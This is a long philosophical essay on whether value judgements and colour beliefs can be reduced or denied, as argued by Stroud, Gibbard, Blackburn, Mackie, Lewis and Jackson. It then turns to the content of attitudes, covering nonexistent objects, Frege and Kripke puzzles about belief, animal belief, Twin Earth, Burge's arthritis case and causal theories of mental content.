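Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard avoid the dilemma because they identify a value judgement by the part it plays in people's lives. They think someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude, not describing a feature of the act. In Gibbard's later version, to think something is the thing to do is, roughly, to plan to do it.

Suppose Farida learns that her brother has cheated an old man out of his savings. She is angry with him, she would refuse to do the same however much she needed the money, and she would feel guilty if she gave in. She also thinks less of a friend who laughs about it. People who feel sick at the thought of oysters don't usually react like this to those who eat them. We can describe Farida's pattern of reactions without saying that cheating is bad, and it seems to separate disapproval from queasiness better than any description of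 how the two feel.

This reply attacks the specification thesis as it applies to values. On this view, Farida's disapproval is directed only at the cheating, and the evaluation lies in how she plans and feels. Stroud could answer that this pattern of plans and feelings isn't enough for evaluation, since a man may be angry with his brother whenever they meet and know that his anger is unfair. To distinguish him from Farida, we want to say that she thinks her anger is *justified*. Gibbard would explain this, too, as a kind of planning, in which she settles how to feel about such acts as well as what to do. Stroud would then ask whether anyone could understand such planning without the idea that some things deserve anger.

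Smart and Armstrong faced a similar question about the woman sorting buttons. A complete record of her sorting still seemed to leave out what she took the buttons to be like. It is less clear that a full account of Farida's plans and feelings leaves anything out, because a plan isn't meant to describe anything. So the reply seems stronger for values than for colours. Gibbard can agree with Moore that nobody can define "good" in purely nonevaluative terms. Gibbard holds that normative concepts can't be reduced to naturalistic ones, as Drew Khlentzos explains in his review of Stroud's *Engagement and Metaphysical Dissatisfaction* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Gibbard wants to explain what people are doing when they use those concepts, which Moore's point does not rule out.

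The harder problem for such views is explaining reasoning. The sentences "That act was wrong" and "If that act was wrong, then whoever did it deserves punishment" together imply that whoever did it deserves punishment. But someone who says only the second sentence need not disapprove of the act. Stroud asks what the words "that act was wrong" contribute to that sentence, since a feeling cannot be expressed hypothetically.

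Blackburn early on proposed that a sentence like the second one expresses an attitude to a combination of attitudes. Someone who accepts it rejects disapproving of the act without favouring punishment for whoever did it. If she disapproves of the act but doesn't favour punishment, she has the combination she rejects. Gibbard similarly explains the inference by the combinations of plans that each sentence rules out. Critics reply that having an attitude one disapproves of is not obviously a mistake in logic. But people do reason about what to do, and plans can conflict much as beliefs do. If I plan to be in Rome all day and also to be in Oslo at noon, I have made a mistake, even though neither plan is true or false.

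Blackburn and Gibbard don't need to attack the commitment thesis for values, because they make value judgements themselves. They will say that cheating is wrong, and they don't think that adding "and that's true" says much more. According to Khlentzos, Gibbard accepts normative truths in this undemanding sense but denies that there are any more robust normative facts. So Gibbard makes evaluations, as Stroud says an interpreter must, and he can recognise that other people make them too.

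It is less clear what he and Blackburn are still denying. Blackburn calls his position *quasi-realism* because he tries to earn the right to talk as realists do. Khlentzos thinks this looks Moore-paradoxical about causes, since the quasi-realist affirms causal connections that don't depend on minds while regarding them as something the mind projects. The corresponding claim about values would be that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Blackburn treats this as one more moral judgement, which expresses opposition to cruelty whatever people feel, and that removes the apparent contradiction. But if he can accept every sentence that a realist accepts, including this one, it is hard to find a negative claim about values for Stroud to argue against.

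### The argument in Stroud's 2011 book

*Engagement and Metaphysical Dissatisfaction* (2011) covers causes, necessity and values. In a passage Khlentzos quotes, Stroud says that the "irreducibility, the indispensability and the pervasiveness" of values together defeat any completely general negative verdict on them. Roughly, evaluative beliefs are irreducible if nobody can say what they are in nonevaluative words, indispensable if nobody can do without them, and pervasive if they turn up throughout our thinking.

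Suppose a philosopher wants to conclude that nothing is good or bad, or better or worse than anything else. She has to recognise the beliefs she is rejecting, and if they are irreducible, she must understand them in evaluative terms. If they are also indispensable, she holds some of them herself. Since they are pervasive, she can't keep them out of the thinking that leads to her conclusion. So if she accepts the conclusion, she will have to reject beliefs she still holds.

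Stroud's 1988 lectures relied mainly on what we need to understand other people. But we can also defend the indispensability of value judgements without mentioning other people. Hana, who thinks that nothing is coloured, could perhaps stop calling lemons yellow and still get through the day. But a woman deciding whether to take the train has to treat some considerations as better reasons than others. Even someone deciding whether to accept an argument against values has to consider whether it is a good one. This gives Stroud a stronger case for values than he had for colours.

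Stroud's case is strongest against someone who rejects every kind of evaluation. A philosopher who rejects only moral values can still believe that some arguments are better than others. She can use such beliefs to decide what to think, and perhaps to work out what it would be for an act to be morally bad. To answer her, Stroud would have to show that moral beliefs are indispensable in their own right, or that nobody could understand them by comparison with other evaluations.

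Stroud didn't think the argument supported a positive verdict either. He even said that reaching one would probably not increase our understanding. This puzzles Khlentzos, because it sounds like the attitude of the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics, who suspended judgement when they couldn't decide between opposing arguments, but Stroud is not a Pyrrhonist. Khlentzos finds no sign in the book that Stroud thought we know torture is wrong in ordinary life but stop knowing it when we do metaphysics. He thinks it more likely that, for Stroud, we know values are real but can't give a positive account of how we know. But Stroud's argument doesn't support that either, since he did not infer that values are real from the fact that we can't do without them.

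### A world without objective values

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people who make moral judgements sincerely claim to describe objective values, but that no such values exist and the judgements are therefore false. Khlentzos points out that Mackie never seems to be describing an alien or incoherent world. Khlentzos says we can understand what a world without objective values would be like, and that we need evidence to tell whether ours is such a world, just as we do with muons, a type of subatomic particle.

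This attacks the commitment thesis. Mackie can accept the specification thesis, because he describes moral beliefs in evaluative terms and then says they are all false. But Stroud never claimed that subjectivism was contradictory, so he can agree with much of what Khlentzos says. People with value beliefs of their own can imagine a world without values. To refute Stroud, we need someone who thinks that *our* world has no values and still understands what other people believe about them.

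Mackie might be able to understand belief in objective values, because he says what such values would have to be like. They would hold whatever anyone thought, and anyone who knew about them would be moved to act by them. We might try to build this idea from familiar parts. Perhaps an objective value would be independent of what we think, as a lemon's shape is, and would move us to act, as wants do. Mackie could then understand belief in objective values as other people understand belief in centaurs, which are also imagined from familiar parts.

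Something could exist independently of us and move everyone who knew about it without being good. Suppose a sound made everyone who knew of it long to hear it again. It would meet both conditions, but it might be worthless. To exclude the sound, Mackie has to say that values would give us a *reason* to act, or that we would be right to follow them. Either claim uses an evaluative idea that he didn't get from shapes and wants.

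He might still understand that idea without believing that it applies to anything, as Leah seems to understand her grandmother's idea of unclean food. Stroud has no better argument against this possibility for values than he had for colours. But Mackie isn't a clear example, because he went on in the same book to discuss how people should live. Stroud expects subjectivists to go on making such judgements, regarding particular murders as vicious while insisting that no value judgement is true.

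### Finding a property that fits

Khlentzos is surprised that Stroud's book doesn't discuss the programme of David Lewis and Frank Jackson, who tried to find a place for things like pain, colour and value in a purely physical world. To apply their method to pain, as Lewis did, we first collect what everybody takes for granted about it, such as that injuries cause it and that it makes people wince and look for relief. Then we replace the word "pain" with a variable and say that something fits this description. If scientists find that the firing of certain nerve fibres fits it, pain is the firing of those fibres.

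For wrongness, the result might begin like this:

There is a property X such that killing people for fun has X, people who believe that their acts have X tend to feel guilty, people can be mistaken about which acts have X, and so on.

The word "wrong" no longer appears in the sentence. If some natural property makes enough of the sentence true, that property is wrongness. This avoids the circularity of defining yellow as a disposition to look yellow, because we look for something in the world that fits the whole description. Khlentzos adds that the method can explain why we can't do without ideas like value, because the things we take for granted define them.

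Lewis and Jackson can accept the commitment thesis, since they believe that some acts are wrong. They reject Stroud's claim that we can't build the idea of a value from ideas of other things, a claim he needs for the specification thesis about values. Khlentzos thinks Stroud wrongly assumes that an idea we can't do without can't be reduced to anything else. Stroud has a separate argument that values are irreducible, based on the failure of attempts to define them. But Lewis and Jackson's method doesn't require a short definition of "wrong", and in the lectures Stroud mostly asserts, rather than argues, that longer and more indirect definitions would fail too.

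One difficulty is that the description itself may use evaluative words. As Khlentzos presents Lewis's view, values are the properties we are disposed to desire under the right conditions. If "right" means good for judging values, the description is still evaluative. Lewis suggested that the right conditions are those in which we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible, and we can describe those conditions without calling anything good. He also needs desires that don't already involve evaluation, so he has to reject the older view that to desire something is to see it as good.

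Stroud would probably object that we can know that people would desire something after fully imagining it and still ask whether it is good. Lewis could reply that a reduction needn't be obvious to everyone who understands the words. People understood the word "water" long before anyone knew water's chemical composition. But Stroud was asking what people think when they think that something is good. Discovering which property goodness is might not tell us that, just as someone could believe that a glass contains water without believing anything about hydrogen.

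Even if the reduction succeeded, it would not help someone who wants to say that nothing is good or bad, because goodness and badness would be natural properties that some things have. Khlentzos mentions another possible outcome for causation. If physics has no place for causes, we might be justified in concluding that there are none, although we would then have to explain why they seemed indispensable. A similar conclusion about wrongness would challenge the commitment thesis more seriously. A philosopher could list what everyone takes for granted about wrongness, find that no property fits the list, and conclude that nothing is wrong. She would know what she was denying, because a property would have to fit the list to count as wrongness. To answer her, Stroud would have to find some evaluative belief that she needed to understand the list.

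## Attitudes whose objects are missing, finely divided or hard to state

In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that things burn by giving off a substance called phlogiston. Phlogiston doesn't exist, yet we can say what those chemists believed. This is a problem for the idea that attitudes get their identity from their objects, because it is hard to see how something that doesn't exist could determine which belief someone has. Two quite different beliefs can also have the same object, and animals seem to have beliefs that no human sentence expresses.

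### Looking for what isn't there

According to legend, the Spanish explorer Juan Ponce de León searched Florida for the fountain of youth. Suppose his cousin searched for El Dorado, the city of gold. Neither place existed, but the cousins had different aims. Ponce de León would have tasted the water of every spring, while his cousin would have looked for goldsmiths.

Searching seems to be a relation between a person and a thing, as kicking is, yet Ponce de León could spend years searching for a fountain that didn't exist, while nobody can kick a ball that doesn't exist. Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who made such questions central to the study of the mind, at first held that every mental phenomenon contains its object. On that view, the fountain existed at least in Ponce de León's mind. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Brentano later abandoned this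 view and accepted that an object of thought may lie outside consciousness or may not exist at all. He came to think it absurd that a man might promise to marry something in his own mind and keep the promise by marrying a real woman. Similarly, Ponce de León was searching for real water rather than something in his mind.

Moran (1996) quotes the philosopher Hartry Field on a broader difficulty, which Field calls "Brentano's problem". Beliefs and desires appear to be relations, and Field asks how a purely physical creature could stand in them. This is hard to explain in the explorers' case because no causal chain runs from the fountain of youth to Ponce de León.

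Colin McGinn, in *The Objects of Intentionality*, accepts that some objects of thought don't exist. When he calls the fountain an object, he means only that it is the target of a search, not that it has some kind of being. This fits an older use of the word "object". In *The Intentionality of Sensation*, Elizabeth Anscombe points out that people once spoke only of objects *of* something, such as sight or desire, whereas the word now usually means a thing in its own right.

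McGinn adds that nonexistent objects needn't be mental. Zeus, for example, is a god who doesn't exist. We can truly say that Zeus is irascible, but there is no fact about anything the stories leave open, just as there is no fact about whether Hamlet has a mole on his left shoulder. It is also impossible for everyone to be badly wrong about Zeus, because he has only the properties that people give him. McGinn thinks such objects can distinguish one mental state from another. In *Intentionality and Space* (2022), he writes that if someone hallucinates pink rats, the rats "serve to individuate" the experience, although the experience itself is neither pink nor ratlike.

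This seems to get the order of explanation backwards. If the fountain has only the features that people give it, we have to know how they think of it before we can tell which nonexistent object it is. So the fountain can't explain why Ponce de León's search differs from his cousin's. The searches differ because each man has a different idea of what he hopes to find.

### Wanting a sloop

People who want ordinary things often have no particular thing in view. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, pointed out that "I want a sloop" can mean two things. The speaker may have fallen in love with a certain boat in the harbour, or may merely want "relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. If "∃x" stands for "there is something, x, such that", we can write the two meanings like this:

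∃x (x is a sloop, and I wish that I have x)

I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop, and I have x)

Quine calls the want for a particular sloop *relational* and the want for any sloop *notional*. Beliefs differ in the same way. Most of us believe that there are spies, but few of us believe of anyone in particular that he is a spy. S. Marc Cohen (2008) thinks that, when the two readings of "I want a sloop" are written in logical notation, the ambiguity seems to depend on where "∃x" stands in the sentence, so "want" doesn't need two senses.

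A notional want has no particular thing as its object, so no object is missing. Perhaps Ponce de León's search was like this, and he was trying to find some fountain or other that restores youth. We can describe his search with "fountain" and "youth", which are words for familiar things, though Stroud denies that we could introduce colour in this way to someone who had no idea of it.

We can't explain what these words contribute just by listing the things they apply to. Quine observes that someone can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, although both classes are empty and therefore the same class. So he tries distinguishing the hunts by properties, which he calls attributes, since finding a unicorn is a different property from finding a griffin. Other philosophers use propositions, but it is unclear what those are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege put them in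 a "third realm" that is neither mental nor physical, and Russell came to dismiss them as "curious shadowy things". Quine disliked both properties and propositions because nobody had a clear rule for when two of them are the same, and he suggested using sentences instead. We would then say that a mouse "fears true" a certain English sentence about a cat. This needn't mean that the mouse knows English, just as calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise needn't mean that there were clocks at the time.

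Ponce de León was looking for a fountain, not a property, a proposition or a sentence. Those are ways of giving the *content* of his search, as opposed to its target. Missing objects therefore don't refute the specification thesis, but they show that it should be about content. As with wishes, we say what someone is searching for by saying what would fulfil the search, whether or not such a thing exists.

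Content and target can also differ when the target exists. In 1774 the chemist Joseph Priestley made a gas that he called dephlogisticated air, because he took it to be air without its phlogiston. Nothing fits that description, but the gas was oxygen. So when Priestley wondered whether a mouse could live in it, he was wondering about oxygen, even though he was wrong about what it was. In an example from McGinn, a man aims at what he thinks is a tree stump but is in fact his father. There are two good answers to the question of what he is aiming at: "his father", which identifies who is in danger, and "a tree stump", which describes what the man has in mind.

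### Seeing a dagger and hallucinating one

Macbeth seems to see a dagger with its handle towards his hand, but there is no dagger. Suppose a man in the next room is looking at a real one, and neither man could tell from how things look which situation he was in. Many philosophers say the two experiences have the same content, roughly that there is a dagger there with its handle this way. That content is accurate only in the second man's case.

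Harman's *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience* (1990) gives some support to this view. When his character Eloise looks at a tree, she experiences the colours as features of the tree and its surroundings. Harman predicts that if she tries to attend to features of her experience instead, she will find only more features of the tree. This counts against Boghossian and Velleman's belief in visual fields that have colours of their own. It also suggests that we should describe Macbeth's experience by describing a dagger, not a dagger-shaped item in his mind.

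McGinn thinks that seeing and hallucinating can also share an object. Suppose a woman is watching a dog called Fido. Someone removes Fido and stimulates her brain so that she notices no change. She is now hallucinating a dog, which McGinn names Rex. Then Fido comes back. Because her experience was continuous, McGinn concludes that Rex was its object all along, and that she had two objects whenever Fido was there, one real and one not. But if someone had swapped Fido for an identical twin while she blinked, her experience would have been just as continuous, and nobody would say that the twin had been in front of her from the start. The content shared by seeing and hallucinating explains the continuity without a second object.

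*Disjunctivists*, such as J. M. Hinton and M. G. F. Martin, deny that Macbeth and his neighbour have the same kind of experience. On their view, if it looks to someone as if there is a dagger, either he sees a dagger or he is in a state that he can't tell apart from seeing one. A shopkeeper may be unable to tell a genuine banknote from a forgery, but that doesn't make them the same kind of thing. Disjunctivism is attractive because it makes the dagger itself part of the neighbour's experience. If the neighbour had only an accurate version of what Macbeth has, it would seem that he could have the same experience without the dagger.

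The usual objection is that a surgeon could in principle produce in Macbeth's brain exactly the activity that a real dagger produces in his neighbour's. If that activity is enough to make it look to Macbeth as if there is a dagger, it should be enough for his neighbour too, and the real dagger isn't needed to explain how things look to the neighbour. Martin replies that, mentally, Macbeth's state consists only in his being unable to tell it from seeing a dagger. So we explain how things look to Macbeth in terms of real seeing, not the reverse. This is hard to accept, since one would expect something about Macbeth's state to explain why he can't tell the difference.

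Both sides have to mention daggers to describe Macbeth's state. Disjunctivism seems to give Stroud little help with colour. If hallucinating something yellow is being in a state one can't tell from seeing something yellow, Hana, who thinks nothing is yellow, has no cases of seeing yellow to compare it with. But she can answer that she means what it *would* be to see something yellow. A disjunctivist might insist that we can understand this only from real cases, but that is very close to what Stroud was trying to prove.

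### One planet, two beliefs

Ancient stargazers called a bright light in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus, without realising that both were the planet Venus. Suppose a shepherd believes that Hesperus is larger than the moon and doubts that Phosphorus is. Both claims are about Venus, but he would bet only on the first. As with Upper Volta and Burkina Faso, naming the thing he is thinking about isn't enough to say what he believes.

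Quine gives the example of Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances and thinks he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he vaguely knows as a pillar of the community and thinks is no spy. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we report a relation between Ralph, Ortcutt and the property of being a spy, we can say that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, but also that he believes Ortcutt not to be one. Quine doesn't think Ralph contradicts himself, because Ralph doesn't believe of anyone that he both is and isn't a spy. The relational report identifies the man Ralph might get into trouble, but it leaves out how Ralph thinks of him.

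Frege called ways of thinking of a thing *modes of presentation*. The shepherd might have two for Venus, one based on its position and appearance in the evening sky and the other on its position and appearance in the morning sky. For Frege, these ways of thinking are part of what the shepherd believes, so his two thoughts have different contents. *Russellians* hold that the content is a proposition made up of Venus itself and a property, such as being larger than the moon, so there is only one proposition for the shepherd to believe. They usually add that he believes it when he thinks of Venus in one way and not when he thinks of it in the other. Both sides therefore use ways of thinking to explain how he bets. But if the Russellians are right, a belief's content is not always enough to identify it.

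### Pierre and the two Londons

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, describes Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks only French and has heard about a beautiful city. He says, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from his neighbours without translating, and comes to say, "London is not pretty." He doesn't realise that Londres and London are the same city, and he hasn't changed his mind about Londres.

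Kripke asks whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. We normally take people to believe what they sincerely say, and we translate "Londres" as "London". By these standards, he believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't. But even if Pierre were a leading logician, he couldn't find his mistake by logic alone.

If we ignore Pierre's French statement that London is pretty, we have to say either that he never believed it, although he was just like other Frenchmen who did, or that he has changed his mind, which he denies. Against ignoring his English statement that London is not pretty, Kripke asks us to imagine an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's memories of his French past. Pierre would then be exactly like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. A shock that only destroys memories can't have given him that belief, so he must already have had it. Kripke finds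 no satisfactory answer to the question of what Pierre believes.

Kripke argues that the puzzle can arise even when a person would describe both things in the same way. This is his reply to the suggestion that Pierre just has two modes of presentation of London, one from hearsay and one from living there. Many people can say of Cicero only that he was a famous Roman orator, and would say the same of Tully, another name for Cicero. They can still wonder whether Cicero and Tully were two people. Pierre might likewise identify both Londres and London as the capital of England, where the Queen lives in Buckingham Palace, as long as he thinks Angleterre and England are different countries, each with its own queen and palace. Kripke knows of no convincing reason to think that a description of England without names would pick out just one country.

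The puzzle can arise within one language. Peter hears of Paderewski the pianist and of Paderewski the Polish prime minister. Because he doubts that politicians are musical, he concludes that there were two men. McGinn argues in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)* that the puzzle can also arise without names and for attitudes other than belief. Pierre could have formed both opinions by visiting different parts of the city, and he might want to live in Londres while wanting to leave London.

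Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, concludes that the "that" clause in "Pierre believes that London is pretty" doesn't give the object of his belief, even though the report is true. He imagines a world in which people have beautified Bristol and renamed it after Sir Ogdred Londer. The French call it "Londres", and the real London has decayed into slums. If someone convinced Pierre that he lived in that world, he would conclude that all his beliefs had been right, even though London is not pretty there. For Lewis, Pierre's belief is about whatever plays a certain role for him, which happens to be London but might not have been.

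Lewis also has a version with no object. In France, Pierre hears that Père Noël brings presents to all the children. In England, he hears that Father Christmas brings presents only to the good ones. He concludes that good children get double shares. Neither thought is about a real person, so we can't explain how the thoughts differ by saying that Pierre has met the same person in two ways.

### Describing a way of thinking

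The specification thesis requires us to describe Pierre's two ways of thinking in nonpsychological terms. We can nearly do this for Hesperus and Phosphorus by mentioning the evening, the morning and parts of the sky. Something similar usually works for Pierre, since one of his thoughts is about the city in the stories he heard and the other is about the city where he rents a room.

Once Pierre identifies Londres and London in the same way, we have no descriptions left to distinguish his beliefs about Londres from his beliefs about London. We would naturally say that he has two stocks of information and has never put them together, but this is a psychological fact about him. One might object that the stocks also differ in a non-psychological way, since he got one from French speakers and the other from English speakers. But this difference seems to matter only because he kept the stocks apart.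 If he had realised on arrival that London was Londres, his information would still have come from two places, but he could have combined it to think about one city.

So a complete account of someone's attitudes sometimes has to include a psychological fact about how many ways of thinking he has. But we still have to mention a city to say what any of them is about.

This matters for colour too. If yellow is a way of reflecting light, a physicist could believe that a lemon reflects light in that way without believing that it is yellow. So naming the property wouldn't be enough to say what Jones believes about the lemon. We also have to convey how he thinks of that property, and the obvious way is to use the word "yellow". This supports Stroud's view that we can't report such beliefs without colour words, but it doesn't show that anyone who uses those words must believe that something is yellow.

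### What the dog believes

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes another dog called Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then runs out and paws at the right spot. Stich sees a good case for saying that Fido has beliefs. We explain a man's trip to the refrigerator by saying that he wants a beer and believes there is one inside, and Fido's digging seems to need the same sort of explanation. Dogs and people are similar and closely related enough that it would be surprising if such explanations worked only for people.

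It is hard to say what Fido believes. He doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in a bone from the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale, and he couldn't tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in suitably flavoured soy protein. If a man knew this little about bones and couldn't be taught more, we would hesitate to say that he had beliefs about them. The same goes for meat, yards and burying.

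Armstrong had replied that when we say Fido believes there is a bone in the yard, we use our words only to pick out the things that his concepts apply to. Generations of animal psychologists might find out what those concepts are. Stich supposes that they have succeeded and drawn up a long list of shapes, textures and chemical properties, and that Fido reacts to something as a bone exactly when it has them all. We still can't say that Fido believes there is something with those properties in front of him, because nobody could believe that without knowing a good deal of chemistry. We can learn from the list which things Fido's concept applies to but not how he thinks of them, much as we can't learn from the name "Venus" how the shepherd thinks of Hesperus.

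Stich thinks we can comfortably say what someone believes only if we share a broad network of related beliefs with them, so he doesn't attribute the problem to our ignorance about dogs. He quotes Davidson, who wondered whether ancient people who knew nothing of the solar system really believed that *this earth* was flat. Davidson thought that a believer needs many true beliefs about a thing to have any belief about it, whereas Stich requires that the believer's related beliefs agree with ours.

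So Fido has states that work as beliefs do, but we can't state their content. Stich thinks that if we call these states beliefs, some beliefs will be neither true nor false. We will also struggle to say whether Fido reasons well, since good reasoning generally leads from truths to truths. If we don't call them beliefs, then whether a creature has beliefs depends on how much it resembles us, and that distinction is no use to a science of behaviour. We might even have to deny beliefs to a future scientist whose theory was nothing like ours. Asked whether animals have beliefs, Stich borrows his young son's answer, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He thinks our ordinary idea of belief doesn't settle the question.

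### Ascriptions that fit only roughly

A defender of animal beliefs can reply that a sentence may tell us something about what Fido believes without matching it exactly. We might say he believes that there is a bone under that spot, or food, or something good to chew. None of these is exactly right, but if his master has secretly dug up the bone and left nothing behind, all three are false, and we can say that Fido is wrong. If the bone is still there, all three are true, and Fido is right. If his master buried a plastic bone instead, some are true and others false, and there may be no answer to whether Fido is right unless something about his surroundings settles it. Some philosophers hope to settle what a frog takes a passing fly to be in the same way.

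On this reply, Fido's belief can be true or false in most of the situations he is likely to meet, even though its content is not fully determinate. We can also judge his reasoning if we choose one sentence to describe his belief and use it consistently. If Fido believes that there is something good to chew under that spot, and that digging will uncover it, he ought to dig. Quine might have been satisfied with this, since he admitted that the boundary between creatures that believe something and creatures that "do not quite" believe it is vague.

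We still have to choose which sentences to consider, because the sentence about the long list of properties is also true when the bone is there but describes Fido's belief badly. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book, Stich explains that we describe someone's belief by relating it to one we might have ourselves. For example, we can say that someone believes Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, though probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted it. We mean roughly that he is in the state that would lead us to say so sincerely. If the two states need only be similar, as Stich went on to suggest, a report can be better or worse. A report of Fido's beliefs will be fairly rough, and a report about an automaton or a language model might be too.

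This later account also bears on the commitment thesis. In 1979 Stich held that to say what someone believes in a given area, we must share many of his beliefs in that area, which is close to what Stroud says about colour. Hana rejects nearly all of Jones's beliefs about colour, so on this principle she should find him as hard to describe as we find Fido. But we can't take up Fido's way of thinking, whereas Hana knows which belief she would be expressing if she sincerely said that lemons are yellow. On the later account, she can use that belief to say what Jones believes, because it only has to be one she *might* have.

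### The thesis that survives

The specification thesis required us to say what an attitude's object is, ultimately in nonpsychological terms. A more defensible version requires us to say how the attitude represents things as being. To do this, we need words for nonpsychological things or features, even if nothing in the world fits the description, unless the attitude is about something like a pain or a mood. The words have to reflect both how the person thinks and what she is thinking about. If no such description can distinguish two of her ways of thinking, we also have to mention that she keeps them separate. For creatures very unlike us, our best words may fit only roughly.

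## How surroundings can fix what a thought is about

To say what Ruth wants, we have to describe rain, but this doesn't explain why her want is for rain and not for some other liquid that looks and feels the same. According to the dependence thesis, her surroundings are part of the explanation. The main arguments for the thesis compare people who are alike on the inside but live in different surroundings.

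### Water on two planets

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth. It is almost exactly like Earth, and some of its people even speak English, but the liquid in its lakes and taps isn't H2O. It is a different compound, XYZ for short, which tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Suppose that Oscar lived on Earth at that time and his double, whom later writers call Toscar, lived on Twin Earth. They had the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue, and differed only in which liquid surrounded them. (Human bodies are largely water, so nobody could really have an exact double on Twin Earth. Philosophers usually ignore this, because the argument works just as well with other substances.)

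Putnam concludes that Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O and Toscar's applied to XYZ. His argument depends on the premise that when Oscar points at a glass and says "this is water", he means that something is water if it is the *same liquid* as what is in the glass, provided that the glass holds what people around him usually call water. It may take a great deal of science to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. If Oscar had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would therefore have made a mistake that chemists could have corrected fifty years later. Someone who thinks that in 1750 the word applied to any drinkable liquid that looked and tasted right, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning, will reject Putnam's premise.

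Something similar happens in real life. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his idea of one was the same as his idea of the other. His word "elm" still applied only to elms, because he shared it with people who could tell the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) adds that British and American speakers use "chicory" and "endive" the opposite way round. A British speaker and an American speaker who know little about these vegetables may therefore have exactly the same idea of chicory but be thinking about different vegetables.

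These examples are about words. In 1975 Putnam said that Oscar and Toscar were in the same psychological state, but according to the New Statesman (2025), he later decided that their thoughts must differ too. That conclusion needs a further premise, which Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, illustrates with his own double. Both of them say "Eisenhower played golf", but the double is talking about a different statesman in a far-off corner of the universe. If that man never played golf, Stich's belief is true and his double's is false. Stich finds it plausible that, as we ordinarily think of beliefs, two beliefs must differ in content if they are about different people and have different truth conditions.

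Boghossian (1997), in *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori*, points out that we could reject this premise. Twin Earth shows only that either content depends on surroundings or it does not settle by itself what a thought is about. Defenders of narrow content choose the second option. When Ruth and Piet each think "I'm hungry", in one sense they think the same thing, even if only Ruth is hungry. Perhaps Oscar and Toscar think the same thing in that sense too. But "water" doesn't seem to work like "I". Putnam expects astronauts from Earth to report that "water" means XYZ on Twin Earth, whereas nobody compiling a dictionary of Piet's English would write that "I" means Piet.

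### Arthritis in the thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, the philosopher Tyler Burge (1979) argues that content can also depend on how other people use words. He describes a man who has had arthritis for years and knows that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. The man comes to fear that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

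Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. From his birth until he tells the doctor about his thigh, his body goes through exactly the same events. He feels the same pains, hears and says the same sounds, and rehearses the same words in his head. The only difference is that in this community "arthritis", as doctors use the word and dictionaries define it, also covers various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

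The conclusion depends on Burge's claim that the man in this second situation probably has no beliefs about arthritis. The word he uses doesn't mean arthritis in that community, and he has no other word that does, so it is hard to see how he could have picked up the idea. In the first situation he believed that he had arthritis in his thigh. So his beliefs differ between the two situations, although his body and his experience are the same.

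Burge also needs the man to have beliefs about arthritis in the first situation, even though he doesn't fully understand the word. An opponent could say that the man had his own idea, which covered thighs as well as joints, and that his belief was true. But then the doctor would only have taught him how other people use a word, whereas he seems to have learned that he was wrong about his thigh. We would also have to deny that he and his doctor both believe he has arthritis in his ankles. There must be a limit to how badly someone can misunderstand the word and still have beliefs about arthritis, because a man who thought it was a kind of fish would hardly have any, however willing he was to be corrected. Burge's patient knows a great deal about the disease, so he seems to be well within that limit.

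Putnam summed up his argument as "'meanings' just ain't in the head". *Foundations of Mind*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's essays, calls this misleading. On Burge's view, the contents of Oscar's and Toscar's heads differ, although the outside world helps to determine the difference. Similarly, a sunburn is on the skin, even though the sun has to have caused it.

### Flies, pellets and food

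Neither example explains how surroundings give a thought its content. In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) remarks that being solvent or married also involves things outside a person's head but isn't about anything. He thinks philosophers should first explain why any mental state represents anything and then return to cases like Twin Earth, because otherwise the two sides just trade intuitions.

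Philosophers often discuss this question using the example of a frog. Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at small dark pellets that someone flicks past them. Suppose a certain brain state triggers the snapping. That state might be about flies, small dark moving things, or food. If it is about flies or food, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, but if it is about small dark moving things, the frog was right, even though it got nothing to eat.

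The simplest causal theory holds that a state is about whatever regularly causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's state, so on this view the state is about flies or pellets, and the frog is right either way. This is the *disjunction problem*, which Jerry Fodor put in its best-known form in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Both dogs and blows to the head might cause a certain thought, but that doesn't mean the thought is about dogs or blows to the head. Papineau gives the example of a belief that there is an ice cream in front of you, which a plastic ice cream or a hologram could also cause. He adds that desires raise a similar problem, because they have unintended results as well as the one we want. A man who drives to see his mother also uses up petrol.

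Fodor's solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Suppose cows make a farmer think "cow", and horses sometimes do too on dark nights. The horses have this effect only because cows do. If cows stopped making him think "cow", horses would stop as well, but if he learned to recognise horses in the dark, cows would still make him think it. Fodor concludes that the thought is about cows. In the frog's case, flies set off the state only because small dark moving things do. If flies grew large and white, they would stop setting it off, but pellets would still do so. So the state is about small dark moving things, and the frog is not mistaken about the pellet.

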